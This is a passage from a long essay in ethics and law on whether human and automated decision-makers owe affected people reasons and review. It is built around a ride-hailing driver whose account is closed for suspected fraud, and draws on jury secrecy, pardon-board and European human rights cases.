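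Although these were not decisions about people, a user's suggestion is reasonably comparable to a note in the driver's file that a colleague finds him suspicious. A language model might close the account because of the note, but its explanation might include only the long routes, much as the manager's might leave out the phone call.

Mayne and colleagues give good evidence that a machine's stated reasons carry some information about its later decisions. They did not put people through the same test, so their results cannot show whether human reasons carry more. Peters knew of no study that had compared the two. The results also do not undermine his main claim, about self-regulation. The models answered each question separately, so an explanation could describe a model's habits but could not change them.

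Machines do show something like the persistence that the face experiments found in people. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) inserted a yes or no into conversations with 22 open models, as if they had already answered a question such as whether chess is a sport. The planted answer shifted their response to a different question about chess. But it was still in the conversation when they responded, and for some questions it pushed them the opposite way, so this behavior falls well short of holding oneself to a reason.

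Developers can build the missing connection, though. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to state rules for handling sensitive requests, compared the rules with what it did, and rewarded agreement. Training it to state more accurate rules raised another model's success at predicting its refusals from 36% to 92%. Training it to follow its stated rules cut its failure rate on a test of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, without making it refuse many more harmless ones. Peters said only that explanation systems "currently" lacked this kind of feedback. Whether a platform's software has this feedback now depends on how its developers trained it, so the lack of it is no longer a fixed difference between machines and people.

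### From opacity to the lack of review

These arguments all concern opacity, but the driver's complaint is that nobody will reconsider his case. To connect the two, a defender of the stricter standard needs a further premise, roughly that the harder it is to know whether a decision was sound, the stronger the affected person's claim to have someone review it.

That is not always true if the purpose of review is to correct mistakes. The manager and the software each wrongly close 30 accounts in 1,000. Without review, drivers lose the accounts a reviewer would have reopened. A reviewer who can question the manager might reopen 20 of the 30. If the same reviewer cannot understand the software's output and reopens only 10, then refusing review harms fewer drivers when software made the decision, even though the software's opacity may make people want review more.

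The reviewer may not need to understand how the original decision was made. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that procedural fairness and contestability depend less on seeing how an algorithm works than on understanding why its decision is correct. A reviewer with the trip records and the driver's dashcam footage can assess whether he committed fraud, regardless of who or what first accused him. She might then reopen 20 accounts whether a person or a machine had closed them, and the lack of review would be equally bad in both cases.

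Günther and Kasirzadeh's point about responsibility does not show a difference between automated and human decisions either. Whoever sets up the software also decides whether to offer an appeal, but the platform makes the same choice about its managers' decisions.

Hill offers a more promising argument. If software makes mistakes that no tester would think to look for, the people it misjudges may be the first to notice, and a platform that refuses to hear them is less likely to find out. A director could look for a manager's more familiar errors without waiting for complaints. But the platform could also search for unfamiliar errors by reopening a random sample of closures, which would not help a driver outside the sample. The platform owes this particular driver a review only if he has an individual claim to one, and it is hard to see why he would have that claim against the software's decision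 but not against the manager's.

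## The view that every decision-maker owes reasons and review

Some philosophers conclude that the driver has a claim to reasons and review against both the manager and the software. Vredenburgh begins with a case that involves no computers. In Kafka's *The Trial*, the authorities arrest and execute Josef K. without ever telling him the charge. Her modern example comes from Washington, D.C., which introduced a scoring model called IMPACT in 2009 to identify weak teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why.

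### What people need in order to speak up for themselves

Both cases damage an interest that Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, a set of abilities that people need inside an institution whose rules they did not write. Representation is the ability to tell the people who make the rules what you need and value. Agency is the ability to plan around the rules, for example by getting the qualifications that a job requires. Accountability, as she uses the term, is the ability to get mistakes and unfairness corrected, which is closer to what Huang and Grote call contestability. These abilities depend on one another. For example, it would make little sense to spend four years building a good record with a platform if a clerical error could erase it and nobody would correct the error.

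Vredenburgh derives a right from this interest by following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who treats rights as limits on a decision-maker's discretion. Such a limit must protect an important and widespread interest from a real threat, and do so better than the alternatives. It must also impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably refuse to bear. She thinks the interest is important enough in hierarchies that people cannot realistically avoid, including private firms that control access to something people can hardly do without. A platform that provides the driver's full-time income plausibly qualifies, even though the driver could look for work on another one. Her examples include platforms that automatically remove workers whose ratings fall below a certain level.

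Under this right, the driver can ask for the rule, the main reasons for applying it to him, and an account of what people generally have to do to satisfy it. He is not usually entitled to know what the manager was actually thinking. The platform might tell him that it closes an account after ten trips in a month run 30% over the predicted distance, because passengers pay by distance, and that fifteen of his trips did so in March. A manager can give this explanation even if she has misread her own motives, so Zerilli and colleagues' evidence that people don't know their own minds does not excuse her from giving reasons.

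Knowing the general rules behind a decision can be enough to expose a mistake. The Australian government used software that identified supposed welfare debts by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so seasonal workers appeared to have earned money in fortnights when they had no work. Vredenburgh reports that once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken notices without a detailed account of their own cases.

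But if the manager looked at the driver's file only because he had been rude on the phone, her explanation could be true and still leave out why he lost his job. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions watch for suspicious patterns and justify their procedures when one appears, as US discrimination law requires of employers who hire one group much less often than another. This might catch a manager who dislikes a certain accent, but a grudge against one driver wouldn't produce a pattern.

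Many people also need help to use an explanation. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was turned down for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 after taking personality tests. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint, but most applicants have no lawyer in the family. Vredenburgh therefore wants institutions to provide free experts and advocates, much as welfare offices provide caseworkers. When Indiana tried automating its welfare applications, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing.

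An explanation cannot reopen the driver's account, even with an expert's help. Vredenburgh therefore treats the right to an explanation as part of a package that also includes an appeals process.

### Planning a life around unknown criteria

In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) focuses more on the future than on correcting past mistakes. He calls a system opaque to someone to the extent that they cannot grasp what causes its outcomes. Roughly, a factor causes an outcome if changing it while holding the other causes fixed would change the outcome or its probability. If better references would have got an applicant the job, poor references explain the rejection. Someone who doesn't know the causes doesn't know what to change to get a different outcome.

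Vaassen's main example is GOV-1, an imaginary program that selects candidates for every government job from a questionnaire. It is fair and more reliable than any panel or rival program. The public trusts it, the government answers for its mistakes, and applicants can ask for a non-AI system to consider them instead. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers. A student who wants a government career cannot tell whether to take an extra maths course or keep her role in the student union, or how much time to spend with friends. Vaassen concludes that GOV-1 undermines her autonomy, meaning her ability to shape her life according to her own goals, and makes her less responsible for whether she gets the job.

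A committee that kept its criteria secret would do the same damage, so Vaassen can demand transparency from both human and automated decision-makers without a double standard. But he disagrees with Zerilli and colleagues about what kind of explanation is good enough. If committee members unconsciously mark down foreign-sounding names, they will not mention it when they give their reasons, but an applicant would benefit from knowing. He wants people to learn about any pattern that reliably affects the outcome, whether or not it resembles a reason. He makes an exception for flukes, such as a Twitter handle that raises the chances of one tiny group by 0.02%.

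This argument fits hiring better than fraud detection. If the driver had known that long routes counted against him, he could have reported the closed road at the time. But a dishonest driver could use the same information to keep his detours just below the limit. Vaassen accepts that openness has this drawback. If students learned that GOV-1 favoured members of debating clubs, many would join just to improve their chances, and membership would become a worse sign of ability. Vredenburgh suggests telling people what produces the desired result instead of which proxies the institution uses, which in a fraud case would mean telling drivers not to commit fraud.

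Vaassen's argument also does not establish a right to review. The visa applicant with 68 points knew exactly how the ministry decided, but could not get a clerk's typing error corrected. The case for review must rest on the interest in correcting mistakes, which Vredenburgh includes and Vaassen mostly sets aside.

### Raising the standard for people

Suppose a platform gives reasons and an appeal to drivers whose accounts a manager closes, but not to drivers whose accounts software closes. It could end this double standard either by extending these protections to all drivers or by abolishing them. Zerilli and colleagues' complaint about unequal treatment does not settle which is better, although their principle that high stakes demand transparency favours extending them.

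Vredenburgh and Vaassen give further reasons for the higher standard. A driver cannot defend himself or plan ahead if he isn't told the reasons for a decision, whether a manager or software made it. Evidence that managers are as opaque as software is therefore a reason to hold managers to the higher standard too.

Human decision-makers already have substantial legal duties in some places. US agencies must give reasons for a proposed rule and invite public comment, and British employers must give an employee reasons for a dismissal on request. Vredenburgh takes such requirements as evidence that the burden is bearable. But they are evidence only for the settings they cover, and a rule about employees doesn't help a self-employed driver.

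The view also counts against human practices that people have long tolerated. A consular officer who refuses a visa without reasons or appeal has much the same kind of power as the manager. Anyone who holds the view has to ask for reform there too, or explain why visas are different.

Vredenburgh thinks that requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, and perhaps stricter, because programmers can often identify an algorithm's main criteria with little effort. Her position is close to Günther and Kasirzadeh's.

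### Whether explanations are the right remedy

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no such right. They consider a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained, a right based on public reason (roughly, the idea that citizens should be able to accept the justification for political power), and a right to a general explanation of an automated system. They find these rights superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what their defenders want. They also object that the defenders demand more justification for some automated decisions than for similar areas of science policy.

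The last complaint is weaker against Vredenburgh, who holds that the right to an explanation covers bureaucracies as well as algorithms. The charge that explanations are unnecessary is harder to answer, because a competent reviewer who looked at the trip records afresh might restore the driver's account without the driver ever learning why he lost it.

He would still need to know what evidence to send her. In four years he might have driven 20,000 trips. If the platform identifies the fifteen it considers suspicious, he can look for the dashcam footage from those days. A list of trips is much less than an account of how the software works, and resembles the charge that Josef K. never received. In many cases, a defender of reasons and review could accept such a list and lose little.

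Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right to explanation. A right may still be justified even if few people need it. Most people will never face a false criminal charge, but they have good reason to want a right to hear any charge against them. The cases may also be more common than they seem, because people who get no explanation often don't find out that a decision was unjustified.

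Cordasco and Véliz, in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, question whether self-advocacy can support a general right to explanation. An explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is reliable and someone independent can check it. But in some decisions nobody can state the right criteria in advance, and the decider has to discover them. For example, a panel choosing the director of a new research laboratory might choose a worse one if it had to rely only on reasons that an outsider could verify. They find a similar trade-off in AI systems. They conclude that when an organisation owes someone a full explanation, the reason is legality, fairness or trust.

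The driver's case is less open-ended than that. Fraudsters may invent new tricks, but the platform does not have to discover what fraud is, and the road was either closed or open. In his case, giving reasons he can check should make the decision more accurate.

### Justifying a decision without tracing its causes

Muralidharan and Savulescu would rather justify a decision than trace its causes. They give the example of Dave, who has advanced cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but would probably cause mouth ulcers and take away his appetite. He comes from a culture centred on food and sees little point in living if he cannot enjoy food. His doctor favours chemotherapy, but a program recommends palliative care.

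If the program were transparent, Dave and his doctor might learn that it had taken his ethnic group into account. This information, though true, could lead them to reject good advice. They would do better with a justification that reminded the doctor how much food matters to Dave. Muralidharan and Savulescu imagine a second program that supplies such justifications, whether or not they match the workings of the first. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, compare this to an appeal in an American federal court, where the appeal judge checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not look for the true motives behind them.

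Vredenburgh could accept much of this, since her explanations don't usually depend on motives either, but it is harder to reconcile with Vaassen's concern about planning. Muralidharan and Savulescu think that justifications help people plan better than transparency does, and this may be true if the system decides correctly. But if a hiring program penalises foreign-sounding names, an applicant who is told only about her references could spend a year improving them and still be rejected.

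Muralidharan and Savulescu acknowledge that a plausible justification can also hide discrimination. They describe a bank whose program refuses a black applicant with a credit score of 680 because the score is below 720. The reason sounds plausible but leaves out that the program typically refuses similar white applicants only at 660. They recommend regular audits, which they say transparent programs need as well.

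An audit might reveal a pattern of unfair account closures. But a driver whose account was closed needs someone to check the justification in his own case, because a program that closes an account wrongly can also generate a convincing explanation.

### Decisions that need no explanation

A ride-hailing platform constantly decides which driver gets the next passenger, and it would be absurd to make it explain each decision to every driver it passed over. The view that every decision-maker owes reasons and review therefore needs a principle for leaving most decisions unexplained.

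Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on who makes it. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but doesn't mind if she has no idea why she suddenly started dancing. In his view, requiring all AI to be explicable would be like requiring all children to be explicable. He likewise sees no need for a bank's software to explain why it flagged a card payment as fraudulent, because the customer can confirm the payment and unlock the card.

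On this principle, the driver should get the same reasons and review whether a manager or software closes his account, because he loses his income either way. Robbins, however, would not let machine learning make the decision at all. He argues that judging an explanation requires already knowing which considerations are acceptable, and that a programmer could then write those considerations into an ordinary program. But that knowledge seems insufficient, because a lender may know that income and debt are acceptable considerations without knowing how much weight to give each. Machine learning could help set those weights.

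In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) would allow opaque software to assist a person who can explain the final decision without referring to the software. The software could pick out fifteen unusual trips, and a member of staff could compare them with a map and write her own reasons. This works only if she really checks the trips. Buijsman cites an experiment in which 181 recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from AI. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate put in less effort and did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate.

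Robbins's bank card example also suggests that quick recourse can make up for missing reasons. If the platform suspended the driver for an hour and reopened his account as soon as he sent the footage, he would have much less to complain about, even if nobody explained the suspension. Robbins's other main example, software that selects moles for biopsy, is less convincing. An unnecessary biopsy does little harm, but a patient could die if the software labels a cancer harmless and the doctor trusts it.

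Vredenburgh exempts low-stakes decisions too, and divides the rest by what they distribute. When an institution imposes serious harms or controls entitlements, it may not use a process so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply with its rules. When it distributes benefits, such as jobs, a more abstract explanation may be enough, provided all competitors are equally well placed to understand its criteria. She uses this distinction to explain why US lenders must give their main reasons whenever they refuse credit, while employers must explain their decisions only when there is evidence of discrimination. The driver already had his account and depended on it, so closing it looks more like imposing a harm than refusing a benefit.

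Explaining such decisions need not take very long. If a member of staff spent half an hour writing reasons for each of 1,000 closures, that would take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. She could not do the same for every fare, and no single fare matters enough to require an explanation. But a driver who gets slightly worse fares every day for a year may lose more than he would from a week's suspension. The right could still cover the rule for allocating fares, which the platform would have to explain only once.

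## The view that a human decision-maker matters even without review

If every decision-maker owes people reasons and review, the platform wrongs the driver in the same way whether a manager or software closes his account. Some legal scholars and philosophers think this overlooks what a human can offer. The manager could have pictured herself in his place, listened to him or taken pity on him, and that might be worth something even if she gave no reasons and nobody could overrule her. These writers mostly write about courts and officials who are subject to some kind of check, so it is unclear how much of what they value would remain in a decision that nobody will reconsider.

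### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that people who judge others should be open to being judged in turn, a condition they call role-reversibility. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who votes to convict could one day be a defendant herself, which helps her grasp how serious the decision is for the person on trial. It also lets everyone see the verdict as a constraint that the community has placed on itself, and that happens to fall on this defendant rather than on a juror. They present this as one of the best reasons to keep juries, not as the reason juries came into existence. Software doesn't meet the condition, because a conviction could not harm it.

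This argument doesn't depend on reasons or an appeal, because a juror could one day be a defendant whether or not anyone can overturn her verdict. It also doesn't depend on jurors being more accurate than machines. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) says that who judges would still matter even if machines produced better results by every measure.

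But few other decision-makers are in the juror's position. A consular officer will never apply for that visa, because she is already a citizen of the issuing country, and the manager doesn't drive for the platform. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, make a similar point about judges, who often hold office for many years and decide about people much less fortunate than themselves.

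Role-reversibility may require only that the roles could have been different, since the consular officer might have been born abroad. Sparks and Jayaram reply by imagining a society that picks its rulers at random in childhood and lets them rule for life. Anyone could have become a ruler, but it would be hard to see the rulers' decisions as democratic. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can say that role-reversibility comes in degrees and that this society has very little of it, but the same is true of the consular officer.

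Automated decisions can also allow some role reversal. An engineer who programs a traffic camera may get a fine from it on the way home, and so may the councillor who voted to install it. In this respect, they are more like jurors than the consular officer is. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, argues that role reversal serves further aims, which AI judges might achieve in some other way. For example, if the aim is to stop judges from imposing harsh rules that they will never have to live under, software has no selfish reason to impose them. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would probably answer that they also care about what a verdict means, not only how harsh it is.

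### Someone to resent

Sparks and Jayaram are more worried about human discretion than about its absence. They follow philosophers such as Philip Pettit, who hold that people are unfree if someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere with their choices. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. A driver whose income depends on a manager has good reason to be careful how he speaks to that manager on the phone, but he doesn't need to flatter software, because it has no will of its own.

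Pettit accepts official discretion only if, among other conditions, people can contest the decision. The driver cannot contest the manager's decision, so by Pettit's standard the lack of review makes her power over him worse. Software wouldn't free him, though. Sparks and Jayaram say that if customers can neither influence nor contest a bank's lending software, it simply transmits the bankers' will, and the same would be true of the platform's software. They still see some advantage in criteria that an organisation fixes in advance, because it cannot then bend them against one person. Much of that advantage disappears if the criteria are secret, because the driver cannot plan around them.

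Even so, Sparks and Jayaram feel uneasy about a machine sending someone to prison. They suggest this is because people can blame and resent an official, and she can feel it, so she is vulnerable too. It makes little sense to resent software, and its designer can often say that she never foresaw the case. Sparks and Jayaram compare this to a marriage, which they think would lack something important if the couple shared every decision equally but neither cared about being blamed by the other. But they are not sure how much this matters, and they admit that society isn't like a marriage.

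This argument works only if the manager can learn of the driver's resentment. He can resent a final decision as much as a provisional one, which may make this argument seem the least dependent on review. But he doesn't know the manager's name and has no way to contact her. If she never finds out what he thinks of her, she is no more exposed to his blame than the software would be.

### A chance to put one's case

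Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, argues that adjudication is distinguished by the chance to present evidence and reasoned arguments for a decision in one's favour. This doesn't necessarily require the judge to give reasons afterwards, as Huq (2020) points out in *A Right to a Human Decision*. Fuller also considers, but doesn't adopt, the idea that the essential thing about a court is having a judge to appear before, since a litigant may offer no argument or even agree to let the judge throw dice. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron connects hearings with respect, saying that law treats people "as though they had a view or perspective of their own to present" (quoted in Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022, *Having Your Day in Robot Court*).

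A person can have a hearing before a decision without having a review after it. The driver had no review, and the manager closed his account without speaking to him, so the argument from participation counts equally against both versions of his case. If she had given him ten minutes to explain the long routes, he would have had less to complain about. But then the two versions would differ in procedure as well as in who decided, and the manager's version might be better because of the hearing.

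Software might be able to hold a hearing too. Chen and colleagues note that, on Fuller's account, automated adjudication is a contradiction in terms to the extent that machines cannot respond to reasons. A language model can now read the driver's description of a closed road and change its answer because of it, so Fuller's requirement is less of an obstacle than it was in 1978. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, people also rated proceedings before an AI judge as fairer if there was a hearing.

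It is harder to say whether software could satisfy Waldron, because it is unclear whether software can respect anyone. But the platform can, and if it built its software to take drivers' explanations into account, it would show them more respect than a manager who lets them talk after she has made up her mind.

### Dignity in European and American law

Some people object that a purely automated decision offends a person's dignity, whatever the procedure. *The right to a human in the loop* (Jones 2017) traces how this idea became part of European data protection law, which gives people a right to have a human involved in certain decisions. France legislated on the subject as early as 1978. American law instead encouraged full automation, on the grounds that computers were fair and objective. The contrast suggests that the link between dignity and human judgement is less obvious than European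 lawyers may think.

Huq doubts that there is a reliable link between dignity and having a human decide. The word "dignity" is vague, and a 2011 survey found that US Supreme Court justices had used it in five different senses. Appearing before a person can also be humiliating. Someone who applies for welfare may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger, who judges her in a few minutes and may dislike her. She might prefer a machine. Huq mentions users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who found it easier to talk to because they "don't feel judged".

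A defender of the dignity argument could answer that feeling judged is different from being treated as an object. Huq's example of the second wrong is a law that would have allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked plane in some circumstances. Germany's Constitutional Court struck it down in 2006, objecting that the state would be treating people as objects. But people would have made the decision to shoot, so a human decision-maker does not guarantee dignity.

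Adding a person to an automated process may not help much either. In *The Ironies of Automation Law*, Jones (2015) warns that lawmakers who simply add a person can harm the value they wanted to protect. Jones gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an airliner carrying 290 civilians in 1988. Their radar system had initially identified it as an enemy aircraft, and nobody was willing to challenge the system. The manager in the driver's case at least made up her own mind, but her silence afterwards showed little respect for his dignity.

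### Mercy and spite

Mercy seems to depend on a human decision-maker more than a hearing does. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, explains that justice concerns what people deserve, whereas mercy is by definition undeserved and legal rules cannot fully explain it. It concludes that mercy will be far harder to automate than justice. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez say that automating mercy is impossible even in principle. They also think that role reversal makes mercy easier, presumably because people more easily pity someone whose place they might one day take.

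Mercy might be impossible to automate. Suppose the platform programs its software to forgive a first offence after four years of good service. A driver who meets this condition is entitled to forgiveness, so granting it isn't mercy. If the software instead forgave one driver in fifty at random, a forgiven driver would be lucky, but nobody would have taken pity on him.

However, he would keep his account in all of these cases, and he might not care whether philosophers called it mercy. If he didn't cheat, he needs someone to find out that the road was closed, rather than mercy. Of the 1,000 drivers whose accounts the manager closes, 970 did commit fraud, and a merciful manager would mostly benefit people like them.

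An innocent driver could gain more from a manager willing to set a rule aside. Suppose the platform closes any account with ten unusually long trips in a month, and a driver reaches that number because an elderly passenger keeps asking him to take her home along the river. The manager could see that nobody meant the rule for a case like this. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be quantified, and that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms might never be able to handle. A programmer could add an exception for passengers who ask for a detour, but only after somebody had thought of it.

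*Mercy in Context* (Gray, 2024) lists several critics of mercy, including Jeffrie Murphy, who calls it a vice that comes from dangerous sentimentality, and Dan Markel, who thinks it is unfair to both victim and offender. It can also be unfair to other offenders. If the manager spares a driver because he reminds her of her brother, the next driver with the same record has a reasonable complaint. Huq reports that after the US Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that sentencing guidelines no longer bound federal judges, differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well.

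A manager who is free to forgive a driver is also free to close his account because he was rude on the phone. If drivers could appeal, the platform could correct many of her spiteful decisions and leave her merciful ones in place, since drivers don't appeal against being let off. Without appeals, both kinds of decision stand. Mercy is therefore a weaker argument for a human decision-maker when there is no review, unless the decision-maker can only make things better for the person affected, as with a pardon.

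### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq considers several grounds for a right to a human decision, including accuracy, participation and the state's duty to act on reasons, and concludes that none of them supports a general right. Mercy is a poor basis for such a right because nobody is entitled to mercy. The wish to deal with a person may be little more than an aesthetic preference, and our children may find automated decisions ordinary. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay sympathetic to Huq, also predicts that people may come to prefer decisions made by AI.

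Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. At a minimum, the software must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the usual performance standards of its industry. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality. A later essay in Psyche clarifies that the right does not guarantee a correct decision. Huq is writing about government. But if the same right applied to the platform, and the platform's software met the standard, the 30 drivers who wrongly lost their accounts would have no claim under it.

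Much of Huq's argument is about human review of machine decisions. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was wrongly refused housing assistance because of an automated background check, and the mistake was discovered only when a conscientious official looked into it. Huq replies that people with bad claims would also ask for review, and that human reviewers might introduce more errors than they removed. That may be true, but it does not affect the comparison between a manager and software when nobody reviews either.

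The point about mercy does affect this view, but its defenders can reply that a driver might have no right to mercy and still have a right to a decision-maker who is capable of it. Similarly, everyone who bought a raffle ticket has a right to be in the draw, even though nobody has a right to win. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez can add that better calibration doesn't answer their argument, because they never assumed that machines would be less accurate.

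Huq also concedes that machines are not suitable for decisions with a moral component, and does not expect this to change in the foreseeable future. The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear. Whether the driver took a longer route than he needed to is a factual question, but whether he should lose his livelihood over fifteen long trips after four years of work is partly a moral one, so on Huq's account a person should probably decide it.

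### Human decisions that the view covers

The view fits a jury better than any other decision-maker discussed here. Jurors could find themselves on trial, they hear the defendant's case before they decide, and they can refuse to convict someone they think the law treats too harshly. A consular officer who interviews an applicant offers a hearing of sorts and might bend a rule, but she will never be in the applicant's position. If she refuses the visa after only reading the file, the applicant gains almost nothing from her being human.

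The driver gains little from having a manager decide instead of software. She might have hesitated before closing his account, which the software could not have done, but she might also have closed it out of spite. She and the software make the same number of mistakes, and he never hears from either, so it is hard to see why he should prefer her.

The platform could give him a better reason to prefer a human decision. Suppose it picked five other drivers at random, let him speak to them for ten minutes and allowed them to keep his account open even if he had broken a rule. They could close only accounts that the software had already flagged for fraud. They would give no reasons, and their decision would be final even if it was wrong. But he would have put his case to people who could lose their own accounts in the same way.

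## Unreviewable human decisions and the terms on which they were accepted

The panel of drivers would work much like a criminal jury, which also makes final decisions without giving reasons. Legal systems have long allowed pardon boards, consular officers, employers and lenders to make similar decisions, though their power was rarely as complete as it first appears, and the justification for it varied.

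### Jury verdicts

English judges once punished jurors for verdicts they disliked. In 1670 the Quakers William Penn and William Mead stood trial in London after Penn preached in the street. The jury would not convict them, so the court fined the jurors and jailed those who refused to pay. One of them, Edward Bushell, challenged his imprisonment, and in *Bushell's Case* Chief Justice John Vaughan ruled that a judge could not punish jurors for their verdict. Jurors could then rely on their own knowledge of local people and events, so a judge could not be sure what had persuaded them. The ruling also protected defendants, because the government could no longer frighten a jury into convicting as easily.

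A jury's acquittal is still final in England and the United States, with few exceptions. A convicted defendant can appeal, for example because the judge misdirected the jury or let it hear improper evidence, but courts usually refuse to examine how the jurors reached their verdict.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017) includes a short history of the rule against jurors testifying about their deliberations. It began in 1785, when Lord Mansfield refused to hear jurors' testimony that they had decided a case by a game of chance. In 1915 the Supreme Court excluded evidence that jurors had set damages by averaging their individual figures. Congress adopted a broad version of the rule in 1975. Under that version, a juror may reveal that an outsider influenced the jury or that it saw prejudicial material from outside the trial, but not what the jurors said to one another.

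The rule applies even to allegations of serious misconduct. After a fraud trial in Florida, one juror reported that several others had drunk alcohol at lunch and slept through the afternoons. Another described widespread drinking and drug use. In *Tanner v. United States* (1987), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the trial court was right not to hear this evidence. They doubted that "the jury system could survive such efforts to perfect it", fearing that losing parties would harass jurors, that jurors would stop speaking frankly, and that juries would become less willing to return unpopular verdicts.

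Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, replied that the rule protected deliberations and that lunch during the trial was not part of them. He quoted the drafting committee's warning that "simply putting verdicts beyond effective reach can only promote irregularity and injustice". Grant (2022), a student note from Georgetown, criticises the majority for asking whether the jury system would survive an inquiry instead of whether the system was adequate.

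The majority's best answer was that a defendant had other protections. Lawyers can question potential jurors before the trial, the judge can watch them during it, and jurors can report one another before they reach a verdict. After the verdict, a court can still hear evidence of misconduct from people who were not on the jury.

In *Peña-Rodriguez*, the Court decided that these protections were not always enough. A Colorado jury had convicted Miguel Angel Peña-Rodriguez of harassment and unlawful sexual contact. Two jurors told his lawyer that a third had said Peña-Rodriguez was guilty "because he's Mexican". The trial judge acknowledged the apparent bias but refused a new trial because the law barred the jurors' testimony. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that a trial court must be able to consider such testimony if a juror has clearly stated that he relied on racial stereotypes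 or hostility to convict.

The majority regarded drunken jurors as an aberration, but racial prejudice as a recurring threat to the whole system. In 1865 and 1866, all-white juries in Texas tried 500 white defendants for killing black people and acquitted every one. The majority also thought that jurors might hesitate to call a fellow juror a bigot. But the exception doesn't help when a juror votes out of prejudice and keeps quiet about it, because the court then has nothing to consider.

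Other features of a jury limit the damage such a juror can do. A typical jury has twelve members, drawn largely at random from the community, who hear the evidence in open court and decide only one case. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has required unanimous verdicts for serious crimes in every American state, so one prejudiced juror has to persuade the others before the jury can convict. (English judges can accept a majority of ten to two.) The manager who closed the driver's account decided alone and in private, and she will go on to decide about other drivers.

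European judges have been less willing to leave a convicted person without an explanation. A Belgian court sentenced Richard Taxquet to 20 years for his part in organising the murder of the politician André Cools. Dalloz Actualité reports that the jury reached its verdict by answering 32 questions from the presiding judge. Four concerned Taxquet, and the jury answered each with only a yes. In 2009 a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held that the jury should have given precise reasons for its answers. The Irish Times' *Court ruling could lead to end of jury trial system* treated the ruling as a threat to Irish juries, and Solicitors Journal's *Judge and jury* compared it to an English chief justice's contempt for juries in 1667.

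In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments are final, took a more moderate position. It held that a jury does not have to give reasons, but the accused must have enough safeguards to understand the conviction. For example, the judge might direct the jury on the law and the evidence, or ask it precise questions. Taxquet still won, because he could not tell from the jury's four bare answers what evidence had convinced it.

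Belgium had changed its law after the first ruling. According to Septentrion (2011), jurors there must now give reasons for a guilty verdict, with help from professional judges. In a separate opinion in Taxquet's case, one judge of the European Court of Human Rights questioned this kind of arrangement, because the professional judges had taken no part in the jury's deliberations. If the professional judges write down a sensible reason that did not persuade the jurors, the defendant may still not know why the jury convicted him.

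Later cases show that a defendant doesn't always need a written statement from the jury. In *Lhermitte v. Belgium*, a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights accepted in 2015 that a woman serving a life sentence could understand her conviction from the questions put to the jury and two later court judgments. The Grand Chamber agreed in 2016, but only by ten votes to seven.

English juries still give no reasons for their verdicts, although an article described on the ECHR Blog (2011) suggests that parts of the Taxquet judgment could be read as a threat to them. In December 2025 the British government announced plans for judges to sit alone in many cases likely to end in a sentence of three years or less. Defendants in those cases would get a reasoned verdict but would no longer be tried by twelve people chosen at random.

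### Pardon and parole

When a pardon board refuses a request, the prisoner's sentence stays as the court set it. This was the main justification for allowing boards to refuse without giving reasons.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut Board of Pardons v. Dumschat* (1981) concerned a man serving life for murder. He had asked the board several times to shorten his sentence, and it had always refused without explanation. He had some reason to hope, since at least three-quarters of the state's life prisoners got some favourable decision before completing their minimum terms. A federal district court held that these odds entitled him to written reasons. The board released him on the day of that judgment, and other prisoners continued the case.

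The prisoners lost by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a prisoner had only a "unilateral hope" of clemency, however often the board granted it. He reasoned that the state did not have to explain the board's decisions, because the law gave the board no criteria and left it free to decide on any ground. Under this reasoning, a legislature can relieve a board of the duty to explain itself by giving it unlimited discretion, even though that is when prisoners have most reason to fear an arbitrary decision.

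Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, accepted that judges often decide important cases without explaining themselves, but he argued that their litigants have other protections, while prisoners asking for clemency have very few. He compared the prisoners to litigants in the early days of the common law, when judges had few written laws to follow and their explanations reassured people that the courts were deciding similar cases in similar ways.

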